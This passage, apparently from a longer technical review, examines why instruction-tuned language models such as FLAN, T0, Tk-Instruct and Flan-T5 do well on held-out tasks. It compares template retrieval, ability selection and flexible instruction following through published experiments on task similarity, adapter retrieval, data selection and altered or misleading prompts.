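Tk-Instruct helps test both reasons. Wang and colleagues tuned T5 models from the smallest version to the 11-billion-parameter one, and the score rose with every increase in size. They report an untuned score only for the largest model, so their results directly show the gain from tuning only at that size. But the tuned T5-large, with about 0.8 billion parameters, scored 48.0, while the untuned 11-billion-parameter model scored 30.2, so tuning almost certainly helped the smaller model too.

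Each Tk-Instruct task has one written definition, so a small model can gain without inventive rewordings of the same task. This counts against the second of T0's reasons but is consistent with the first, because Tk-Instruct is also a T5 model. The result also counts against the capacity explanation. If 40 tasks can use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, 757 should have far exceeded that of a 3-billion-parameter model, yet its score was still rising.

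A third difference is that only FLAN's untuned baseline received prompts suited to an untuned model. For the 30-billion-parameter OPT, tuning lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA's science questions from 57.2% to 50.6% with prompts adopted from GPT-3, but raised it from 45.5% to 76.7% with FLAN's templates. If the tuned and untuned models each use their better prompt, the gain is 19.5 points. A small model could therefore appear to gain or lose from tuning depending on the prompt, which may explain some of T0's improvement at 3 billion parameters.

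Iyer and colleagues report no size threshold like FLAN's, because tuning helped OPT at both 30 and 175 billion parameters. But Wei and colleagues tested no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so the 30-billion-parameter result does not contradict theirs. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT is a better test. With the GPT-3 prompts, its average zero-shot accuracy on 14 datasets rose from 54.4 to 56.9% after tuning. The entire gain came from two NLI datasets, CB and RTE, and average accuracy on the other 12 fell slightly. This result falls between the general decline that Wei and colleagues found and T0's much larger improvement. Pretraining and model design probably explain more of the disagreement than size does.

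Results from still larger mixtures support the same conclusion. In 2022 Chung and colleagues at Google tuned T5 and the much larger PaLM on 1,836 tasks, producing Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. Iyer and colleagues compare these with versions of OPT that they tuned on all 1,991 of their own tasks. The table gives the models' scores on two benchmarks before and after tuning. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. The prompts contained five worked examples for MMLU and three for BIG-Bench Hard.

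| Base model | Parameters (billions) | MMLU, before → after | BIG-Bench Hard, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 | 25.9 → 54.9 | 29.5 → 45.3 |
| PaLM | 62 | 55.1 → 59.6 | 37.4 → 47.5 |
| PaLM | 540 | 71.3 → 73.5 | 49.1 → 57.9 |
| OPT | 1.3 | 25.9 → 29.5 | 27.9 → 26.5 |
| OPT | 30 | 26.1 → 43.2 | 28.4 → 30.9 |
| OPT | 175 | 34.2 → 47.1 | 30.2 → 35.7 |

Within the OPT series, the two larger models gained more than the smallest, much as FLAN's results would suggest. But PaLM gained less at 540 billion parameters than at 62 billion, and T5, the smallest Google model, gained the most. Before tuning, T5 scored near chance on MMLU's four-option questions, although it had trained on about a trillion tokens. A natural explanation, based on ability selection, is that T5 had learned much relevant knowledge that it could not express in response to a prompt, while PaLM could already do so when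 given examples. However, MMLU is not a new type of task for these models, because their tuning included other multiple-choice questions.

Flan-T5 also beat the tuned 175-billion-parameter OPT on both tests, with a sixteenth of the parameters and a similar number of tuning tasks. Iyer and colleagues note that OPT's pretraining text contained only 180 billion distinct tokens. They also cite a finding that models with T5's design, which process the whole input before writing an answer, benefit more from fine-tuning than next-word predictors of similar size. The models differ in too many ways to identify one cause, but a large tuning mixture doesn't make up for a weaker base model.

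### Several wordings for the same task

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset so that FLAN would not depend on one wording. Using ten templates instead of one had a negligible effect with one dataset per task type, and no effect with four. They suggest that models this large may not easily overfit to a single task.

T0 benefited more from additional prompts per dataset. Sanh and colleagues compared the untuned model with versions trained on one prompt per dataset, an average of 5.7, and an average of 8.03. Training on one prompt already improved performance substantially. Going from one to 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread of scores across test prompts on 7. Going from 5.7 to 8.03 raised the median on 9 and narrowed the spread on 8.

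The extra prompts in that final step change the task as well as the wording, for example by asking for a plausible question to go with a given answer, so the gain from that step is at least partly an effect of more tasks. The step from one to 5.7 prompts is a cleaner test of wording, and it improved performance, but unevenly. Sanh and colleagues think their prompts helped more than FLAN's because theirs were more diverse. Another possibility is that T0, with less than a tenth of FLAN's parameters, was more likely to overfit to one wording.

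A model that responds to the meaning of an instruction should give the same answer to paraphrases, so one would expect it to have a narrower spread. When Sanh and colleagues added datasets instead of prompts, the median rose on all five NLI datasets at each step, but the spread narrowed on only one at the first step and two at the second. T0 could therefore get better at a held-out task without becoming less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

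### What the instruction has to contain

Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN needed written instructions by training two versions without them on the same kinds of data. The first version's training examples contained only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. The second version's examples also had a label before each input that named the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The table gives average scores on four held-out task types. Its first row gives the untuned model's average scores on the same datasets, using GPT-3's prompts.

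| Training prompt | Test prompt | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | GPT-3's prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
| Input only | Instruction | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Label | Instruction | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Label | Label | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Instruction (FLAN) | Instruction | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

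Training without instructions brought no gain on average, so practice at many tasks is not enough by itself. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the model was given instructions for the first time in the test. The model with task labels in both training and testing did not have this handicap, and it achieved about half of FLAN's gain, so a prompt that distinguished the tasks was enough for that half.

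On NLI the label-trained model even beat FLAN. Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to its score of 83.9 on the very small CB dataset. Replacing that score with FLAN's 64.1 gives both models the same NLI average, 56.2. Written instructions therefore had no clear advantage over labels on NLI, where the premise and hypothesis already show what the task is, but they had a large advantage on closed-book questions and translation. This pattern fits the view that instructions help the model identify the task, which is compatible with both template retrieval and ability selection. Anyone who attributes the results to flexible instruction following would have to explain why a full sentence was no better than a label on NLI.

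In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the same comparison on a model that answers questions about images. They used 13 datasets to train a component that passes visual information to a language model, and kept another 13 for testing. Training with instructions, with labels or with bare inputs gave similar results on the training datasets. On the held-out datasets, only training with instructions clearly improved on the original model, while the alternatives stayed about level with it. Some held-out datasets belonged to task types used in training, so the average does not isolate performance on new kinds of task. The language model, Flan-T5, was already instruction-tuned and stayed frozen throughout, so the experiment shows only that instructions helped connect images to an existing ability to respond to text.

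Another experiment by Wei and colleagues replaced written prompts with soft prompts. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors, ten in this case, that gradient descent adjusts to suit a task. They fitted soft prompts for the eight SuperGLUE tasks, using both the untuned base model and FLAN models that had not trained on the type of task in question. With 32 examples per task, FLAN averaged 78.1 and the base model 63.8. With the full training sets, the gap was still 8 points. Some of the benefit of tuning must therefore come from something other than a better ability to read written instructions. Tuning may have improved the underlying skills or made existing skills easier to draw out with any kind of prompt.

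Wang and colleagues varied the content of instructions most systematically. They trained copies of the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct on different prompt formats and tested each copy on all of them. These are the ROUGE-L scores for four of the formats:

| Training prompt | Tested with label | Tested with definition | Tested with two examples | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label (dataset and category) | 21.2 | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
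| Definition | 17.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 12.7 | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 12.4 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The definition-trained model lost almost 9 points when it was given only examples. The example-trained model did far worse when given only definitions, scoring 22.4, which was lower than the model trained only on labels. Training on both largely solved the problem. Tuning seems to have taught each model to use the kind of information its training prompts contained, a narrower skill than working out what someone wants in general.

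Definitions help, since the definition-trained model scored more than twice as much with them as the label-trained model did with labels. But a definition usually lists the possible answers, as the one for COPA does ("1" or "2"). That information alone can raise a free-generation score, even if the model doesn't use the rest of the definition. Two examples, which also show the answer format, led to a slightly higher score than a definition. Adding examples of wrong answers to the full prompt made no difference, and explanations of the examples lowered the score.

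Held-out performance can depend even on how the examples in a prompt are separated. Iyer and colleagues included worked examples in some of OPT's training prompts, separated by a fixed number of line breaks, hoping that the model would make better use of examples in tests. On held-out word analogies with five examples, this model scored 36.5, while a model trained without examples scored 55.9. Changing only the separator in the test prompt raised the first model's score to 55.8.

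## How much held-out tasks resemble training tasks

Template retrieval can explain a gain on a held-out task only if the training data contains something close enough to reuse. Wei and colleagues and the T0 team judged closeness by task type but disagreed about the boundaries between types. Later experiments varied closeness directly, for instance by training on a single task, on the data nearest to a test set, or on the most similar examples first. These experiments, from 2022 to 2024, mostly used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by 2026 standards.

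### One training task in place of hundreds

If a model handles a new instruction by reusing one familiar task, training on that task alone should work about as well as training on everything. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this with T0's training data in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*. They trained a separate adapter, a small network inserted into the layers of an existing model, on each of 296 prompts from 36 datasets. Each adapter added 100 million parameters to a T5 model whose own 3 billion parameters stayed fixed. They compared these adapters with T0-3B, the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, which had trained on hundreds of prompts together.

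Seven of the 296 adapters had a higher mean accuracy than T0-3B on T0's 11 held-out datasets. The best scored 54.63, against 51.43 for T0-3B. It was trained only on Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, in a template named "no prompt text". Judging by its name, the template gives the passage, question and options without any written instruction. If so, this model outperformed T0-3B, which had trained on hundreds of instructions, without training on any.

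The adapter's whole advantage over T0-3B comes from three sentence-completion datasets. Accuracy rose from 75.1 to 89.6% on COPA, from 27.2 to 43.8% on HellaSwag and from 84.9 to 97.1% on Story Cloze. On the other eight datasets the adapter averaged about one point less than T0-3B, and on RTE it scored 49.5%, no better than guessing. The adapter was trained on Cosmos QA, where the task is to choose the most plausible answer about a situation. Choosing the most plausible continuation of a situation is much the same task. The result supports FLAN's stricter rule for commonsense tasks. T0 was also trained on Cosmos QA, so some of its own gain on the completion datasets may come from that training.

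Jang and colleagues chose their best adapter by its scores on the test datasets, and the highest of 296 scores is always partly luck. Its lead over T0-3B shrank to 1.3 points (48.1 against 46.8) on 13 BIG-bench tasks that played no part in the choice. Of the 296 adapters, 289 did not beat T0-3B, so whether training on a single task is enough depends on the task.

The best training task depends heavily on the form of the answer. On eight held-out tasks that require written text, the best adapter was trained to summarize dialogues from the SAMSum dataset. It averaged 44.8, compared with 38.0 for T0-3B, but scored 9 points lower than T0-3B on the 11 classification datasets.

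### Choosing training data by similarity

A developer with a new task has no test scores for choosing an adapter, so Jang and colleagues also built a way to pick one automatically. For each adapter they stored 100 of its training examples, 29,600 in total. They turned each example into a vector with a sentence embedder, a network that gives similar texts similar vectors. The embedder's input was the filled-in prompt followed by the permitted answers, or by "None" if the task called for free text.

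For a new task, the procedure draws 32 unlabelled examples, embeds them in the same way, and finds the stored example with the largest inner product for each one. The inner product is a standard measure of how well two vectors match. Each stored example found this way counts as a vote for the adapter trained on it, and the adapter with the most votes answers every question in the new task. For example, if 15 of 32 COPA items are nearest to examples from a Social IQa prompt, 10 to examples from a Cosmos QA prompt and 7 to examples from other prompts, the Social IQa adapter handles all of COPA.

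This system is pure template retrieval, because it handles a new task only by applying what it learned from one training prompt. It scored 53.48, two points above T0-3B, and did better on 8 of the 11 datasets. Template retrieval is therefore enough to explain scores as high as T0-3B's on these tests, though this doesn't show that T0-3B works the same way internally. The procedure has the advantage of seeing 32 unlabeled examples of the task at once, while a zero-shot model sees one.

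Picking the adapter that turned out best on each dataset would have given 63.37, more than the 60.76 of the 11-billion-parameter T0. This upper bound is generous, because some of the 296 adapters will do well by chance on a dataset as small as CB. Automatic retrieval also did worse than T0-3B on the eight writing tasks, scoring 32.6 against 38.0. When the "new" task was one of the training tasks, retrieval found the right dataset for 280 of the 296 prompts, so its difficulty is with tasks that have no exact counterpart in the library.

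In *Data-Efficient Finetuning Using Cross-Task Nearest Neighbors*, Ivison, Smith and colleagues (2022) retrieved individual training examples instead of whole tasks. They used an untuned T5 to encode T0's prompted training data, about 100 million examples. For each of 14 test datasets, they took up to 1,000 unlabelled examples, retrieved the 500 nearest neighbours of each, and removed duplicates, which left between 0.1 and 2% of the training data. They then trained a fresh 3-billion-parameter T5 on those neighbours alone. The resulting models scored 3 to 30% higher than T0-3B, in relative terms, on 12 of the 14 datasets.

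They also recorded where the neighbours came from. The table gives the two largest sources for eight of the test datasets, then the scores of three models: one trained on the neighbours, one trained on a random sample of the same size with every task equally represented, and T0-3B. Scores are accuracy, except for DROP and CaseHold, which use F1.

| Test dataset | Main sources of its neighbours | Neighbours | Balanced sample | T0-3B |
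|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause or effect) | CoS-E, commonsense questions (53%); Social IQa (39%) | 95.0 | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| Story Cloze (story ending) | Social IQa (52%); Cosmos QA (32%) | 95.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 |
| HellaSwag (continuation) | ROPES, reading comprehension (27%); Cosmos QA (22%) | 33.1 | 29.3 | 28.2 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | Adversarial QA, reading comprehension (47%); Quoref, reading comprehension (21%) | 31.0 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
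| Winogrande (coreference) | Social IQa (62%); PAWS, paraphrases (9%) | 50.6 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| WiC (word sense) | Quora question pairs (60%); PAWS (11%) | 54.9 | 57.5 | 51.1 |
| RTE (NLI) | AG News, news topics (27%); XSum, news summaries (15%) | 74.0 | 78.0 | 70.4 |
| CaseHold (legal holdings) | Multi-News, news summaries (30%); CNN/Daily Mail, news summaries (27%) | 37.2 | 38.7 | 30.9 |

The training data includes the kind of similar examples that template retrieval would need for COPA and Story Cloze. More than four-fifths of the data retrieved for these tasks consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and both scores are close to perfect. A strict reader could say that T0 held out only new datasets of a familiar kind of task here.

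The balanced sample complicates this reading, because it was chosen without looking at the test task and still gave about four-fifths of the neighbours' improvement over T0-3B. Across all 14 datasets, the neighbours averaged 51.3, the balanced sample 50.4 and T0-3B 46.5. An ordinary random sample of the same size, in which large datasets outweigh small ones, scored only 45.9, so the proportions of the mixture matter a good deal. The balanced sample also beat the neighbours on 6 of the 14 datasets, including RTE (78.0 to 74.0). After further tuning on a few dozen labelled examples of each of the 11 T0 datasets, the two approaches were almost level, at 64.1 and 63.6.

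One reason may be that the encoder finds similar text, which does not always come from a similar task. RTE's premises are largely news, so its neighbours are too, but sorting news by topic gives no practice at entailment. Ivison and colleagues print the two nearest examples to an RTE item about whether a ban on the ivory trade has protected elephants. Both are customer reviews, one of lottery software and one of a toy that would not fly, each with a question about whether the review is favourable. In a separate run on Super-NaturalInstructions, leaving the instructions out of the search made the resulting models slightly better (49.5 against 49.2), which suggests that the matching relies mostly on the input and hardly on the task description.

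A held-out task can resemble a training task in both text and format and still mislead a model. The Quora prompts ask whether two questions are duplicates, while WiC asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For "She sat on the bank of the river" and "The bank was muddy", the right answer in WiC is "yes", but a model that compares the meanings of the whole sentences, as it would for Quora, answers "no".

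On Super-NaturalInstructions, the model trained on the neighbours beat the one trained on random data more clearly, scoring 49.2 to 45.7 on ROUGE-L across 12 held-out tasks, with 5% of the training pool. Tk-Instruct, trained on the full pool, scored 50.7. But most of the 3.5-point lead over random data comes from one entailment task, on which the model trained on random data scored 13 and the one trained on the neighbours scored 50. A score of 13 again suggests answers outside the permitted set, so much of what the other model learned from the neighbours may have been which words to use.

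### Why question answering transfers so widely

Some training tasks help with almost everything. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Tasks Are Born Equal*, found that training on a few key tasks beat training on the full mixture, and that removing those tasks substantially lowered performance. Most of the key tasks were question answering. Jang and colleagues likewise found that multiple-choice question answering generalized best of T0's eight training categories, and that three commonsense datasets (Cosmos QA, Social IQa and DREAM) did consistently well. The same pattern appears in encoder models, which classify text rather than generate it. *Enabling Natural Zero-Shot Prompting on Encoder Models via Statement-Tuning* (2024) found that when question answering was added to a training set of fixed size, scores rose sharply on every test task, including unrelated ones.

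Zhou and colleagues conclude that question answering encodes general knowledge that transfers to many tasks. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, at least for the Cosmos QA adapter. It was trained on at most 50,000 examples, all about everyday situations, and T5 had already been pretrained on far more text. A simpler explanation is the form of the tests. T0's prompts turn inference, coreference and sentence completion into questions with a short list of answers, so training a model to choose among listed answers trains it for part of every test. If so, question answering closely resembles all the held-out types, and holding out types by name doesn't remove that resemblance. Sanh and colleagues had already conceded this for the ReCoRD dataset.

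*ZeroPrompt* (2022) reports a similar leak between task types with different names. The experiment held out news classification and added other task types to training one after another. Adding intent classification, in which the model labels what a user wants, raised accuracy on news classification from 17 to 49. In both tasks, the model assigns a short text to one of several categories. Adding tasks about pairs of sentences lowered the news score by 7 points, although it raised NLI from 32 to 37. Training on news classification itself raised the news score from 50 to 81. Intent classification, the most similar task, therefore accounted for about half of the total gain from 17 to 81.

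The most systematic study of such relations is *TASKWEB*, by Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023). For every pair among 22 datasets, they trained a model fully on the source dataset, tuned it further on 1,000 examples of the target, and compared it with a model tuned on those 1,000 examples alone. Across several models and tuning methods, this took about 25,000 runs. Many results match intuition, such as Cosmos QA helping Social IQa (a transfer score of +0.15) and the Quora question pairs hurting Cosmos QA (−0.12). But Social IQa also helped RTE (+0.10), although judging social situations looks nothing like judging entailment. Similarly, Jang and colleagues' Social IQa adapter scored 61.3% on RTE, level with T0-3B, while their Cosmos QA adapter did no better than chance.

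Transfer also depends on direction. Task A's effect on task B had the same sign as B's effect on A in only 97 of 210 pairs. The usual measures of similarity give the same value in both directions, so they cannot fully predict which training tasks will help.

Kim and colleagues put this to use by selecting five source datasets for each of T0's 11 test datasets. Their method, TaskShop, looks for routes through other tasks. If training on A is known to help B, and B's examples resemble those of the new task, then A becomes a candidate. They compared several ways of choosing the training data for a 3-billion-parameter T5:

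| Training data | Mean accuracy on the 11 datasets |
|---|---|
| T0-3B's full mixture | 52.9 |
| Five datasets chosen by TaskShop | 60.7 |
| Five datasets nearest in text | 56.6 |
| One dataset of the same category, chosen by hand | 57.3 |
| All datasets except the target | 58.2 |
| Five datasets chosen at random | 50.5 |
| Five datasets that TaskShop ranked worst | 47.1 |

Choosing training tasks by measured transfer scored four points higher than choosing them by text similarity, which did worse than using all of them. The comparison with T0-3B is less fair. Kim and colleagues removed only the target dataset from training, so a model tested on RTE could train on other NLI datasets, which T0-3B never saw. Their result is therefore about new datasets, not new task types. The ten-point gap between well-chosen and random sets of five tasks is more informative.

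### Held-out tasks without a close relative

The opposite test is to remove from training every task related to the test task and see whether instruction tuning still helps. Gupta, Jiao and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *InstructDial*, which used 48 dialogue tasks. They held out six and dropped related groups of tasks from training, such as all those about relations between speakers. Their main model started from BART0, a 406-million-parameter model already tuned on T0's mixture. The table gives accuracy on five of the six held-out tasks. Its last two columns are for models whose training included examples of the test tasks themselves.

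| Held-out task | BART0 | After dialogue tuning | With 100 examples per test task | With 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most relevant reply | 22.2 | 66.7 | 77.1 | 90.7 |
| Begin a reply with a given phrase | 4.2 | 56.3 | 72.2 | 83.7 |
| Choose the answer to a question | 58.5 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 83.3 |
| Name the relation between two people | 6.3 | 17.8 | 28.0 | 62.7 |
| Check a reply against evidence | 33.7 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 77.4 |

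Tuning on other dialogue tasks tripled the score on choosing a reply but barely helped with checking a reply against evidence, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the poor results on naming relations and checking evidence to a lack of similar training tasks. Template retrieval predicts this, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results and did not measure similarity. Naming relations may simply be hard, since even 5,000 examples raised the score only to 62.7. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the evidence task, where the model reached 77.4 after training on it.

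In the evidence task, the model must say whether a text supports a reply, refutes it or does neither, which is NLI in a different setting. The full-size T0 improved on NLI without training on it, so the lack of a closely related training task can't be the whole explanation. BART0's small size may also have contributed, although larger models had trouble with the task too. In the same experiment, T0-3B scored 33.1 and GPT-3 scored 37.3.

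In other splits, Gupta and colleagues found tasks that their models could not do zero-shot at all, including filling in a missing turn of a conversation and writing a reply that ends with a given phrase. The models learned these tasks quickly from a few examples, which suggests that they already had most of the skill, consistent with ability selection.

A task can also be new because it combines two familiar ones. Jang and colleagues used a single instruction to ask mT0-3B, a multilingual relative of T0, to summarize an English text and translate the summary into another language. The model had trained on the summarization data and the translation data separately. If a model follows instructions flexibly and can do each step, it should do both, while a model that retrieves one template should stop after one step.

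In the printed outputs, the model summarized one article in Spanish, as requested, but summarized another in English and never translated the summary into Korean. Its ROUGE-L score averaged 9.7 over five target languages, with 16 for Spanish, 20 for French and under 2 for Korean. Five languages and a deliberately selected set of outputs are not enough to show how often the model skipped the translation.

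For comparison, Jang and colleagues trained one model to summarize and five to translate, then merged them in pairs. If θ stands for the parameters of the base model and θ₁ and θ₂ for those of the two trained models, the merged model has parameters

θ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ),

where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how much of each change to keep. The merged models averaged 12.4 and won in four of the five languages, with most of the lead coming from Korean and Japanese. They lost in Chinese, by 2.4 to 6.7. Jang and colleagues had picked the right two models by hand for each test, however, and thereby did the part of the work that consists of understanding the instruction. The merged models are evidence that two separately learned behaviours can combine inside one set of parameters. They say little about whether an instruction can bring that combination about.

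### The first 160 examples

If template retrieval is right, each held-out task depends on a similar training task, so average held-out performance should rise gradually as training tasks are added. If ability selection is right, tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows, and a small amount of almost any training data might be enough.

*The Right Time Matters* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA-2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, every ten steps during instruction tuning. On held-out tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, its average ROUGE and exact-match scores rose from about 15 to over 35 in the first ten steps, which used 16 examples each. By then the model had seen examples from at most 160 of the 746 training tasks. For most test tasks, it had probably not yet seen a closely related one.

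This counts against retrieval as the source of the early gain, but the model may not have become better at the tasks. If the reference answer is "yes" and the untuned model writes "yes" followed by twelve more words, exact match is zero. ROUGE-L is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the reference and the output, which is 2/(1 + 13), or 14 out of 100. If tuning teaches the model only to stop after the answer, it scores 100 on both. The prompts also contained two worked examples, from which a model can copy the form of the answer. Wang and colleagues had found that copying one example's output scores 28.5 on the same collection of test tasks, not far below 35. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because He and colleagues used a small test sample and randomized generation.

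He and colleagues also distrust ROUGE and exact match, partly because these scores fluctuate and can jump abruptly. They prefer loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the reference answer. On all three of their data collections, the loss on held-out tasks reached its lowest point within 50 steps, or 800 examples. Loss is smoother, but it doesn't separate skill from format either. For example, on a yes/no question, an untuned model might give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.1 each and spread the remaining 0.8 over other openings. If the answer is "yes", the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If the model then learns that only those two words are allowed, but not which one is right, each gets 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.69, although its accuracy is still no better than chance.

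The same doubt applies to the main result of He and colleagues, which concerns the order of training. They held out 225 of the 1,825 tasks in the Flan-mini collection at random and used text embeddings to measure how similar each training example was to the test set. They then trained one model on the most similar examples first, one on the least similar first, and one in random order. Held-out loss fell fastest and lowest with the most similar examples first, and slowest with the least similar first. In a follow-up, the loss of a model trained on the least similar examples first dropped further once it reached similar data after about 950 steps, while a model that received only dissimilar data showed no such drop. They conclude that generalization in instruction tuning depends on similarity between individual examples, whatever tasks those examples belong to.

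The order of training examples clearly matters, but He et al. embedded the answer along with the instruction. The "nearest" training examples are therefore partly those whose answers look like the test answers, and training on them early would teach the answer format early. Randomly splitting the 1,825 tasks also puts many closely related tasks in both the training and test sets, since several tasks can come from the same type. Testing whether similar examples teach the skill would require ranking the permitted answers and tracking accuracy, as Sanh et al. did for T0, but He et al. tracked only loss in these experiments.

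He and colleagues also tried training on one task at a time. The loss on some held-out tasks fell suddenly, at step 150 for one and around steps 400 and 450 for two others. These drops seem to have come when training reached a related task that helped, which would be some of the most direct evidence for template retrieval. However, each test task had at most five examples, and for at least one task the sudden drop disappeared when He and colleagues drew a different set of five.

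### Similar text and similar tasks

He et al. cite earlier research to show that performance rises with the similarity between training and test data. One of the papers they cite, *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023), mostly did not find this. It compared benchmarks with two large pretraining collections, C4 and the Pile, using six measures of similarity based on word pairs, text embeddings and the probability that a model assigns to the text. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the measures had a statistically significant correlation with scores on multiple-choice tasks from a smaller edition of BIG-bench. Individual questions that resembled some pretraining document were no easier than the rest.

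Their study concerns pretraining data, so it doesn't directly contradict results about tuning data. In a check that bears more directly on tuning data, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on GLUE, a benchmark of language-understanding tasks. The model was no more accurate on test examples that closely resembled a training example than on others. But it had trained on all of the tasks, so it had seen thousands of examples of the same kind as even the most distant test example.

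Flan-T5, the only instruction-tuned model that Yauney and colleagues tested, tended to score lower on BIG-bench tasks the more their distribution of word pairs differed from that of the pretraining text. The correlation (−0.67) was the strongest in their BIG-bench results but did not meet their strict threshold for significance. The untuned T5 showed almost no such relation (−0.10). Yauney and colleagues mention that a model has to do reasonably well on some tasks before similarity can explain which ones, and this may explain the difference between the two models.

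Similarity did predict performance when they kept the task the same. They had a model classify posts as coming from a bicycle forum or a theoretical computer science forum, and accuracy fell as they translated more of each post out of English. When they instead asked whether the same posts had gone up before or after noon, the model could only guess. The text was exactly as close to the pretraining data as before, so a measure based only on the text can't distinguish the two tasks.

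A difference in method helps reconcile Yauney and colleagues' findings with those of Ivison and colleagues and He and colleagues. Yauney and colleagues compared different benchmarks, which mixes the effect of similarity with that of difficulty. The other two studies kept the test fixed and changed the training data, which is a better way to find out whether similar data helps, but does not show what kind of similarity helps. Yauney and colleagues found that their similarity measures disagreed about which tasks were close to the pretraining data. They do not claim to have disproved that similarity matters, and note that all of the benchmarks may be so close to ordinary web text that the remaining differences have little effect.

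*LMD3* (2024) responds that similarity can account for much of the variation in performance "given the right measure and lens of analysis". That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on the wrong measure. For example, He et al. compared nine measures with their loss curves before choosing a combination of two. To test a measure chosen this way, researchers need to fix it in advance and use it to predict scores on tasks they didn't use to choose it.

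## What happens when the instruction is altered, emptied or contradicted

The experiments on similarity changed a model's training data. A more direct test of whether a model uses an instruction is to keep the input fixed and change the instruction. If the model uses it, the output should stay the same when the new wording has the same meaning and change to match when the meaning is different. In the earlier notation, this compares p(y | I, x) with p(y | I′, x), where I′ is the new instruction. The comparison can distinguish the three explanations only if they predict different outputs for I′, and for many alterations they don't.

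### One review under four instructions

For the negative film review "A fine cast is wasted on a dull script," the table gives the answer that each explanation predicts under four instructions.

| Instruction | Template retrieval | Ability selection | Flexible instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: "Is this review positive or negative?" | negative | negative | negative |
| Emptied: "positive, negative" | negative | negative | negative, as the likeliest meaning |
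| New labels: "Write foo if the review is positive and bar if it is negative." | "negative", or a guess between foo and bar | bar, if pretraining taught the model to use codes defined in a text | bar |
| Reversed: "Write positive if the review is negative, and negative if it is positive." | negative | most likely negative | positive |

The first two instructions can't separate the explanations, because a person who saw only a film review and the words "positive, negative" would also guess what to do. With the new labels, the model has to use the instruction, because nothing else links "bar" to a bad review. The reversed instruction is harder still, because the familiar answer is permitted but wrong.

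When the labels are reversed, a model that keeps doing the familiar task scores near 0% accuracy, one that guesses scores near 50%, and one that follows the instruction scores near 100%.

### Irrelevant and misleading questions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for NLI. Some described the task properly. Others put an unrelated remark between the premise and the hypothesis, or included a question about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. Without examples, only the T0 models did much better than guessing on RTE, so the zero-shot results cover only those models.

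T0++, the version of T0 trained on 55 datasets, scored 78% on RTE both when the template asked whether the premise justified the hypothesis and when it asked whether the text was grammatical. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would always say "yes" and score 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when a remark about the inflections of Middle English replaced the question.

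The average results are more favorable to the models. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did no better with proper instructions than with misleading ones, but the 11-billion-parameter version did better with proper instructions than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones. T0++ did better with proper instructions than with any other category. So sensitivity to the instruction seems to have grown with model size and the number of training datasets.

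T0++ was never trained on NLI, so its tendency to do NLI regardless of the question can't come from NLI examples in tuning. However, it could have learned the BoolQ routine in tuning, and that routine would answer many RTE items correctly regardless of the sentence in the middle. An ability from pretraining could produce the same result.

Webson and Pavlick also fine-tuned several models on 4 to 256 labelled NLI examples per template. The models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. The choice of answer words mattered far more. With 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small text classifier, was 22 points higher when "yes" stood for entailment than when "no" did. An irrelevant question answered with "yes" or "no" often worked better than a proper instruction answered with "cat" or "dog". Webson and Pavlick contrast this with people, who can learn an arbitrary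 code in a few trials. But the models had to work out the code from the examples, because the prompts never stated it. The result shows how strongly models associate "yes" with entailment, but not whether they could follow a code stated in the instruction.

The argument from irrelevant prompts also assumes that people would do badly with them. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested this on about 500 crowdworkers, who each began with a single test item and got no feedback. With the Middle English remark, people gave the correct NLI answer 79% of the time. T0++ and Flan-T5 both scored 83%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. Someone who sees a passage, an odd remark, a claim and the choices "yes" and "no" will reasonably assume the question is whether the passage supports the claim, so a model that does the same may be sensibly robust.

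For misleading prompts, Webson and colleagues chose items on which the prompt's question and the NLI question have opposite answers. One passage states that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The prompt asks whether the passage shares many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is "yes", but the answer to the NLI question, whether the passage entails the sentence, is "no".

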